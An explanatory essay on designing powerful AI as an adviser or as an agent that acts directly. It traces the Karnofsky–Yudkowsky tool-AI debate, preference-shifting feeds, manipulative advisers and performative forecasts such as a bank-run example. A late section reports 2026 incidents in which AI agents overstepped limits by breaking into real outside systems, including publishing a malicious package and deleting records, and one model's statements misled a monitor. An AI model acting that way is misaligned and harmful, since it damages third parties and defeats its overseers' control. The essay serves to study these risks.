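# Advising versus acting directly on people as a design choice for powerful AI

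## What separates advising from acting

An AI system can affect the world by giving people advice that they follow or by acting directly. Designers choose between the two, and the choice matters for safety because people can decline to follow advice. For example, a route planner and a self-driving car can use the same city map and the same method to find the fastest route. The planner shows the route to a driver, who can ignore it if she knows that a bridge along the way closes on Sundays. The self-driving car follows the route without a driver making that decision.

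Advising and acting systems make the same calculation but use the result differently. *Tools versus agents*, by Stuart Armstrong, sets out this distinction, which he takes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Both kinds of system first compute which action would maximise a chosen quantity. An advising system, which Karnofsky calls tool AI, then summarises the result for a user, while an acting system carries out the action.

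An *advisory system* changes the world only through what a person decides after receiving its outputs. The outputs of an *acting system* change an environment, or a person, without a human decision in between. The *final actor* is whoever takes the last step that turns a plan into an effect and could still decline to take it. The driver is the final actor when using the route planner. In the self-driving car, nobody on board is the final actor, even if a passenger can reach a brake pedal. She can interrupt the journey, but she doesn't take its last step, because the car drives on if she does nothing.

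Whether an AI advises or acts depends on how work is divided between the software and people, so the same model can do either. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They imagine one model with the same tools and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and vary only the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator decides what to look up while the software suggests search terms. A consultant comments on the software's plan and can pause the work, but may be unable to take over. A company can move a product along this scale by changing a setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of the company's programming assistant on several of its plans now start in a mode where an automated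 check, instead of the user, approves each command.

An *agent* is a system that selects actions for their expected effect on some goal and carries them out. A system can have one of these two properties, selecting for effects and carrying out actions, without the other. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that no definition of "agent" is widely accepted, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also requires persistence over time and an open environment. An *oracle* is an AI restricted to answering questions. LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in its wiki entry *Oracle AI*.

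Some machine learning terms help distinguish advising from acting. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, over many examples or attempts, so that its outputs score better. Optimisation is any search for the option that scores highest on some measure, such as speed of travel. A reward is a score that a program or a human rater gives to something the system has done, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

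### Four questions inside one distinction

People who contrast advising with acting are usually asking who takes the last step, whether the system picks its outputs for their effects, whether its influence passes through the person's understanding, and whether the person can refuse in practice. By all four criteria, the route planner advises and the self-driving car acts, so the pair makes the distinction look simpler than it is. Other systems count as advising by some of these criteria and as acting by others.

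| System | Last step | Picks outputs for their effects | Works through understanding | Refusing is practicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Driver | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-driving car | Car | Yes | No | Only by interrupting |
| Thermostat | Thermostat | No | No | Only by switching it off |
| Feed tuned for long-term engagement | Viewer | Yes | In part | Yes, with effort |
| Deceptive adviser | Person advised | Often | No | Yes, but on false information |
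| Approval button under pressure | Person approving | Varies | Varies | No |

A thermostat set to 70°F switches the heater on whenever the room is colder than that. It acts all day without planning anything and without anyone making a decision. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) test whether a system is an agent by asking if it would change its policy, the rule linking what it senses to what it does, if its actions had different effects. The thermostat fails this test because, if the heater were replaced with a cooling unit, it would still switch the unit on in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent.

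They reach the same verdict on most systems that learn from reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many episodes, learns the sensible rule because it earns more reward. Once training stops, the rule is fixed, and this thermostat copes with a swapped heater no better than the hand-wired one. Its behavior was selected for its effects only during training. The same could be true of an adviser, so observing its current behavior may not show whether its advice serves some outcome. One also has to know what its developers rewarded.

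Recommender systems show the opposite combination. They choose which posts or videos to put in front of a viewer, who taps or scrolls on. Suppose the developers reward the system for the total time she spends on the site over six months. A suggestion's score then depends partly on how it changes her. A video she enjoys less today can score higher if it leaves her with a taste that brings her back, and training will favour that video whether or not anyone intended this preference shift. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, note that even simple predictors can behave this way under some training procedures, shifting users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

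The route planner also optimises, but it counts as advising because it ranks routes by how long each would take to drive, rather than ranking displays by what they would lead the driver to do. If it came to exaggerate the delays on one road because drivers on the other road bought more coffee, it would be acting on drivers, even though its screen would look the same as before.

Chan and colleagues list directness of impact, the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating, as one of the traits that make a system more agentic. They list goal-directedness and long-term planning separately. They point out that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but have no agency in the paper's sense, because the robots' actions affect only the product on the line.

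A very capable adviser's plans may be too long or too technical for anyone to judge directly. This would weaken what looks like the safest arrangement in the table, in which the AI only speaks and its user thinks over each recommendation before acting on it. Armstrong expects such plans to be something like a sequence of computer commands, or instructions to fund one laboratory and email one politician, and concludes that the person is really judging the summary. If the system scores summaries by whether people will later agree that they were good, a plan to lobotomise everyone could come top under the description "cure all humans". The user would still take the last step, but she would have decided on something other than what she was doing. The adviser would have bypassed her judgment, which is the mark of manipulation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes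 a less extreme version, in which an AI first builds trust and then tilts a choice between two ordinary options. Armstrong's scenario assumes a system whose workings nobody can inspect, and a commenter on his post objected that Karnofsky probably had a transparent one in mind. That is a fair objection to his conclusion about tool AI, but it also implies that a human last step protects people only as far as they understand what they are approving.

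US medical regulation already depends partly on whether clinicians can understand software's advice. Under US law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria, including that it offers recommendations and that the clinician can independently review their basis. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), interprets the recommendation criterion as excluding software that replaces or directs the clinician's judgment. It also treats software for urgent decisions as failing the review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It still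 oversees a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, even though a clinician makes the decision in both cases.

Lack of time, money or workload can leave a person unable to refuse what an AI recommends. For example, an operator might have to press a button before a system reroutes power. She has a few seconds to decide, no second opinion, and a blackout to answer for if she declines and turns out to be wrong. She is formally the final actor, but in practice her approval only adds a short delay.

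The EU's Court of Justice considered a commercial case similar to this button. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to banks. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. The court disagreed (CJEU, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, so the EU court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under EU data protection law. The German court had also pointed out that if the score counted only as advice, the applicant could not get a full explanation from SCHUFA, which would not count as the decision-maker, or from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had weighed her data.

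The ruling rests on how rarely banks went against the score, which does not show that they could not. People may accept nearly everything because refusing has bad consequences for them, because checking is tedious, or because the proposals are mostly fine. Anthropic reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of requests to run a command, yet reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the 97% alone is little evidence that users find it hard to refuse. But the gap between commands and plans suggests that people do refuse when they can weigh the question, and do so much less when it is one of dozens or hundreds in a day. On this view, the final actor can realistically refuse a proposal when they have the time and information to judge it and can bear the consequences of saying no.

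### Acting on an environment and acting on a person

A self-driving car changes a person's environment. Other acting systems change the person, as an insulin pump does when it adjusts a patient's dose from glucose readings without anyone confirming it. The difference affects how well people can correct a mistake. If the car takes a wrong turn, the passenger's judgment is unaffected, and she can complain or get out. A system that alters someone's mood, desires or beliefs also alters the faculties she would use to notice the error and object to it.

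The feed is advisory about what plays on the screen, since the viewer chooses, but it comes close to acting directly on her tastes, because she never decides to want different things. A single output can therefore be advice with respect to one effect and an action with respect to another, so a designer who calls a product advisory should be able to say which effects the label covers.

### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

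*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for safe AI from LawZero, an AI safety organisation whose leading figure is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead starts from the machine. It divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system: a scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred ones. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

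Their examples show that small changes can move a system along the second scale. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, has no goal if its training only rewards it for matching its probabilities to what it observes. If the training counts one category double, the classifier has a preference. A language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but further training on human ratings, or surrounding software that sets it a goal, can easily make it goal-directed.

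An advisory design limits a system's affordances by confining it to a display or a voice and leaving the rest to people. It does not by itself limit goal-directedness, as the feed shows, or intelligence, which an adviser needs. Fornasiere and colleagues are right that a highly intelligent system with strong goals and no affordances cannot affect the world, but an adviser has at least one affordance, its answers. LessWrong's entry on oracles makes the same point and adds that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could have a deep impact through its answers alone. LawZero's own design therefore restricts goal-directedness as well as affordances. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which set out an earlier version of the plan, justifies using both restrictions as redundancy.

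The three components address only two of the four questions. Affordances bear on who takes the last step, and goal-directedness on whether the system picks outputs for their effects. Whether the person understands and whether she can refuse are facts about her and her circumstances, which can't be learned by measuring the system. The way a system is used can also change after its developers have finished it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could repeatedly ask a purely advisory AI what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and connect the answers to software that carries them out. The software would then act on the same model's answers without a person reading them first.

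## The argument for AI that suggests and people who carry out

The distinction between tools and agents that Armstrong discusses began with a critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that Holden Karnofsky published in May 2012. The institute studied how to build "Friendly" AI, meaning an agent whose goals would stay good for humanity however capable it became. Karnofsky objected that its researchers simply assumed that a very capable AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of the critique, including his case for tool AI as the alternative.

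### Replacing execution with display

Karnofsky suspected that any intelligent system has to consider and score its options before carrying one out, though he called this an intuition and said he was not highly confident in it.

If scoring and executing are separate steps in the code, programmers can keep the scoring and replace the execution. The program then describes the best action instead of carrying it out, and also lists the action's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. As evidence, Karnofsky said that practically all existing software could run this way. Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, gave its answers aloud, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

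He also argued that a program of this kind has no reason to trick its user, since deception would help only if the output were itself a means of raising some score. Google Maps, his main example, does not score higher when a driver accepts its route. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a deliberately misleading display. For the same reason, he distinguished tools from oracles, which he thought the institute pictured as agents locked in a box.

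He concluded that an AI in tool mode would be far safer than the same AI in agent mode but still extraordinarily useful. People could read a plan before following it. They could also ask the tool what an agent with some proposed goal would do, before anyone built that agent.

### What the planner has to contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He worked from a sketch of a program that Karnofsky had written. In the sketch, a loop runs through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes by what the user wants, and reports the winner. Yudkowsky pointed out that four parts of this program name a job without describing how to do it:

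- working out what the user wants
- modelling the world well enough to predict what each action would cause
- finding good plans without checking every possible one
- explaining the chosen plan to the user.

Searching for plans is harder than the loop makes it look. Even route planners use computational shortcuts, and some standard methods guarantee only that the route they find is within a known factor of the best. Anyone can measure a Rubik's Cube solution by counting its moves, yet by Yudkowsky's account researchers took about 30 years to establish that some positions need 20 moves and to find an algorithm that never needs more. A plan from a very capable AI would therefore reflect how the AI searches as well as what the user asked for. To beat human planners, the AI would also have to do original research and write its own programs.

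Programmers can still leave out the instruction to execute the final plan, so none of this rules out Karnofsky's split. But scoring plans is now a long process rather than something like a lookup. The software may run code and gather information along the way, and any of that could have effects before a person sees a plan. Yudkowsky mainly concluded that a tool and an agent would look much more alike inside than outside, and that building either safely would take the same expertise.

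### Reporting the plan

Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive depends on the reporting step, which his sketch covers in one line. Yudkowsky imagined asking Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, why a player should move a certain pawn. The true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planning AI recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify even that the protein would fold as the AI predicts.

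The obvious remedy is to require plans that people can understand, but the program must then choose between explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs. Written as an objective, the harmless-sounding phrase "report the plan" requires the program to model the user, predict how accurate the user's beliefs would be after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis.

Yudkowsky used an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur to show how an AI that only gives advice could go wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will die soon whatever he does, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable, so he kills himself. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the prediction proves accurate only because he heard it.

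Changing the objective replaces one fault with another. If the program scores well when the patient has a good outcome, it can tell him something false that leads him to take the right medicine. If it scores well when he is happy, it can raise its score by persuading him to take drugs that make him happy.

Karnofsky replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's post that the display need not optimise anything. His example was AIXI, a mathematical specification of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. A program could compute AIXI's best policy, print it by a fixed procedure, and use a second fixed procedure to answer questions about the policy's effects. It would have no code for carrying the policy out. People would study the printout, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy themselves.

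Yudkowsky thought there would be nothing legible to print, because AIXI predicts its sensory inputs using programs that may represent the world in ways no human would recognise. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could answer questions about a plan's effects. Suppose two plans would both get a grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program may omit this loss if it has no information that she values the music, but one that tries to list every effect will never finish.

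Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does not reason like a driver, yet its map lets drivers understand the route. Yudkowsky countered with the example of the winning entry in a competition to predict which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its recommendations would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of explaining them, but neither man checked.

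Karnofsky's fixed printout does deal with the problem of the cheapest cure, since nothing in it chooses wording to drive the patient to act. But a printout that ignores who is reading it will often leave the reader baffled by a complicated plan. Developers of language models have mostly trained them on human ratings instead, so that their answers come out in a form that raters like. The essayist Gwern Branwen observes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later extended) that raters easily fall for text that is fluent but wrong. A model trained this way has been rewarded for winning approval, including mistaken approval, so Karnofsky's premise does not hold for it even if it only talks.

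Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to state exactly what people gain by routing an AI's plans through a person, and had not made much progress. He stopped short of calling human approval worthless.

### Data collection and racing

One objection Karnofsky anticipated was that an AI may need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can show what it would collect and why, and a person can decide. Programmers might also allow it a short list of safe actions, such as queries to a Google service. Later, they could drop review steps that experience had shown to be unnecessary, one domain at a time.

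Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that anyone who released a powerful agent for that reason would be ignoring conventional caution, and would be unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory of Friendliness. He thought the right response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

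This answered the institute well, but it is a weak defense of tool AI, which protects nobody if most developers choose something else. It also implies that choosing an agent is reckless, when it is often routine. Yudkowsky noted that computers reallocate their memory and cars change their fuel mix without a person's permission. Asking someone in such cases is more trouble than the answer is worth.

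### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern expanded this into an economic argument that customers want advice only as a means to results. A traveller would rather be driven than get excellent directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip about a share that will be cheap for a few microseconds.

The pressure to let AI act directly grows as AI gets faster. Gwern bases this on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In his example, human oversight takes half of a trading system's time, so making everything else instantaneous would only double its speed.

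Suppose, for illustration, that a machine takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a reviewer takes ten minutes to approve it.

| Machine's time | Reviewer's time | Total | Speed compared with the start | Further gain from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1× | 2× |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.8× | 11× |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 2× | 101× |

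The reviewer does the same work in each row, but the amount the company gives up by keeping her rises from a factor of two to a factor of a hundred.

The calculation applies to the delay on a single decision. A company that mainly wants to process more decisions can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, which adds wages but doesn't slow each decision. A ten-minute delay also hardly matters for a drug candidate that faces years of trials. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain. His essay also lists a dissenting work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically.

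People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which players use chess programs during the game. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the software suggested, and this still won games. By his account, from around 2007 a growing share of victories came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess suits this handover unusually well, since everyone agrees on what winning is and a lost game harms nobody. An AI that advises on medical treatment or public spending has no such agreed measure of success, and the person it advises may be the only one who knows what the advice should aim for.

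### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that a system that can choose its actions learns better than one that passively receives data, so agents will end up giving better advice too.

Suppose a component fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a program must find the threshold to within one degree. It needs on the order of 1,000 tests if the temperatures are random, but about ten if it can choose each one, starting at 500 and halving the remaining range every time. In the general result that Gwern cites, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of *ε* from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*).

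He gives AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a larger example. It first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained. Programs that learn only from records can also have odd gaps. Some respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the data tried them. A tool with such gaps may be harmless as an agent but still give terrible advice.

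But most of these actions can still leave the last step to a person. The program in the temperature example could propose its ten tests and let an engineer run them, which is how Karnofsky thought tools should collect data. AlphaGo practiced with far more moves than anyone could approve, but it made them all on simulated boards. The argument is strongest where a system must learn from many real-world attempts, as a robot learning to grip objects might.

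Letting software choose how it learns also carries a risk. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a tool that plans how to search for an answer. Its plan begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt the search. If the software can carry out that plan, it acts before it has displayed anything.

### A proof that agents are at least as good

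Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. Its possible policies therefore include all of the tool's, and the best choice from a larger set is never worse than the best choice from a smaller set inside it. If *T* is the set of policies open to the tool, *A* the set open to the agent, and *V* the measure of performance, then:

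*T* ⊆ *A*, so max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*

He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

Under these conditions the inequality is correct, but it concerns performance on *V*, which is whatever the developers measure, so it applies to safety only if *V* includes safety. If *V* leaves out something people care about, a larger set of policies offers more ways to score well while damaging it. The additional policies, which a tool is designed to exclude, are the ones that take effect without anyone's consent.

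The inequality also compares the best possible policies, but people are affected by the errors of the policy that training actually produces. Suppose that an agent is right 99% of the time, that each correct action adds 1 unit of value, and that each error removes 200. On average it loses about 1 unit per action. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten and reviewing uses up 0.2 units per action, the average becomes a gain of about 0.6. If an error removes only 5 units, the agent does better alone, gaining 0.94 per action against 0.79 with the reviewer. Whether to keep a person in the process depends on how much harm a mistake does and how many mistakes the person catches, which are empirical questions.

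An agent that judges the stakes correctly would work this out and ask for help when they are high, as a defender of agents could point out. But in several incidents in 2026, agents misjudged the stakes.

### Agents in late 2026

On adoption, Gwern's forecast has been more accurate than Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI. *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) reports from an interview with the laboratory's head that Google is moving its Gemini models from giving answers towards carrying out tasks for users. Anthropic has also moved in this direction by letting an automated check replace the user's approval of each command.

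But people still do much of the work. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), which drew on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The laboratory found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern if people are the slow step, but a shortage of computing power could also produce it. But in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In science, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the new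 bottleneck.

The 88% figure covers steering and contributing, which differ from having a veto. A programmer who sets the direction in the morning and reads the result in the evening has contributed without deciding on anything the agent did in between.

### Intrusions into real systems

Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and the connection was open. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the models alternated between reasoning and acting with no human turns.

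Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and when that failed it found a free disposable email service. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

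Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped once it concluded they were real. When researchers reran it from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued, so the stop may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

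When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it regarded the first three cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had rejected that explanation, finding instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real did little to change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The failure appears to be rare, but a single run reached fifteen outside systems.

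The Australian case began when OpenAI asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed. On June 19 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to make the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, run instructions sent through the portal's public interface. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

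OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12 and emailed the responsible agency on September 10. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" and said its direct implications were minor. His government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly.

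### What a human step would have changed

Approval of the final result would have prevented none of this. The Medicare agent was assigned to produce research for people to read, which makes it advisory if one looks only at the end product, but it did its damage while gathering the data. Karnofsky answered this objection about data collection in 2012, and his answer fits the case well. A tool would have displayed the suggestion that non-public files on a government server might be useful, along with a way to get them, and a person could have said no.

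Requiring a person to approve each step that touched an outside system would probably have stopped the Medicare breach, since nobody needs to know much about servers to see that a question about public spending doesn't justify breaking into one. It would also have alerted someone that day instead of almost two months later. It would not have shortened the month OpenAI took to email Australia after recording the breach, because that delay was human.

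The Anthropic cases are less clear. The tests were meant to attack computers, and the people running them thought the environment was sealed off. A reviewer who believed this would have expected break-ins and had little reason to refuse them. She might have become suspicious when Mythos 5 started trying to pay for a phone number. But she would also have been reading the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated, which misled one of the automated monitors that Anthropic later tried on the transcript. A reviewer who saw only the commands, or who checked independently whether the target company existed, would have been harder to mislead.

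A refusal from a person would probably have worked. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 stopped when it had unambiguous evidence, which a person could have supplied. The early version of Opus 4.6 could not abort its task, so anyone able to end the run would have helped.

A person approving each step would have had to stay attentive through as many as 34 hours of mostly routine commands, and studies of how well people check machine advice give reason to doubt that they could. Step-by-step approval would also have defeated the purpose of tests meant to show what a model does on its own. Requiring approval only for actions that reach outside a known set of machines would be far less burdensome, but in these tests the software enforcing that rule would have had to account for internet access that the people in charge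 did not know existed.

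## Answers that change what they predict

The program that was asked for the cheapest cure made its forecast come true by announcing it. Its objective was to eliminate a disease, but a program can also change what it predicts when its only objective is to forecast accurately.

A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research, traces the word to "performative utterances" in the philosophy of language, such as "I promise", which do something by being spoken. Some performative predictions help to bring about what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a roadmap for the chip industry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Other predictions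 make what they predict less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), discussing betting markets on elections, notes that a candidate's supporters may stay at home if her victory looks inevitable.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning that the probability it announces equals the probability of the event once people have reacted to it. Perdomo (2025) recounts this history in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

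### Scoring a forecast

Developers who want honest forecasts need a scoring rule that gives honest forecasts the highest average score. A *proper scoring rule* does this, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Let *S*(*p*, *q*) be the average score for reporting probability *p* when the true probability is *q*. The rule is proper when *S*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *S*(*p*, *q*) for every *p*, and strictly proper when every dishonest report has a lower average score. Large language models learn to predict text under a strictly proper rule called the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next.

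The quadratic score is easier to work with. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the average score for reporting *p* works out as:

*S*(*p*, *q*) = *q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)²

The first two terms depend only on the event and measure how predictable it is. They add up to 1 when the outcome is certain and 0.5 for a coin toss. The last term is a penalty for error, which disappears when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who cannot change *q* can improve the score only by reducing this penalty, but one who can change *q* can also improve it by making the event more predictable.

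### A forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

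The subtracted part is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these are the three fixed points, and each would be an honest forecast. Replacing *q* with *f*(*p*) in the quadratic score shows which forecast scores highest.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Predictability | Penalty for error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
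| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The last row uses *f*(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946, which gives a predictability of 0.946² + 0.054² ≈ 0.898 and a penalty of 2 × 0.054² ≈ 0.006. No other forecast scores as well, so an AI that maximised its score would announce that a run was certain. That forecast would be only slightly wrong, but an honest forecast of 10% was also available and would probably have left the bank standing.

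This AI only advises, since each depositor decides whether to withdraw. But no single depositor can control whether the bank fails. Although each can refuse to act on the forecast, withdrawing may still be sensible if the others are likely to withdraw.

Requiring the AI to be honest would not be enough to protect the bank, because the forecasts of 10% and 90% are both honest and get the same score. The score therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that would harm depositors less.

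### How far the problem extends

The bank run is an invented case, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. This holds for any strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough.

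A small change to the honest forecast shows why. If the AI announces 91% instead of 90%, the chance of a run rises to about 90.6%, and the extra predictability adds about 0.01 to the AI's score. The forecast is now off by less than half a percentage point, and because the penalty squares the error, it subtracts less than 0.0001. Honesty can be optimal only where a small change in the forecast wouldn't make the outcome more predictable.

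They also show that the forecast's influence on the outcome limits its error. Under the quadratic score with two outcomes, the error is at most half the influence. For example, if moving the forecast by one percentage point never moves the outcome's probability by more than 0.1 points, the best-scoring report is wrong by at most 5 points. This is somewhat reassuring for forecasts that few people act on. But the limit applies only to the error, which was just 5.4 points in the bank run, and a forecast with a small error can still have a large effect on the outcome.

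For events with two outcomes, developers can make the error as small as they like with a different scoring rule, one that penalises inaccuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast can move the outcome by up to one point, and developers want the error to stay within one point. Under the kind of rule used in the proof, accuracy near two-thirds counts for about 4,000 times as much as accuracy near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that works has a similar imbalance, so an AI trained this way might forecast badly where accuracy counts for little. It would also still favour either the highest or the lowest of the honest forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

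Developers mostly train forecasters on records of the past, which no forecast can change, so these models may have no incentive to search for influential answers. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, suggests several ways the incentive could still arise. A model might learn to compare possible answers by their expected score and keep doing so once people read its answers. Developers or the market might also keep whichever models are most accurate, which selects for influence even if nobody rewards it directly. A content feed can similarly improve its predictions by making its users easier to predict.

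Training can avoid rewarding a model for influencing the outcome if it treats the outcome as fixed. LawZero's Scientist AI also relies on training that does not reward influence. In one method that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, developers publish a forecast, observe the resulting probability, and adjust the next forecast to match it, repeating this until the forecast stops changing. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%. The method yields an honest forecast without favouring a run, but whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the starting forecast.

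### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can harm people even when nothing in the system selects for influence. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. Researchers train a model on old records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good forecast, meaning those with slow-growing tumours.

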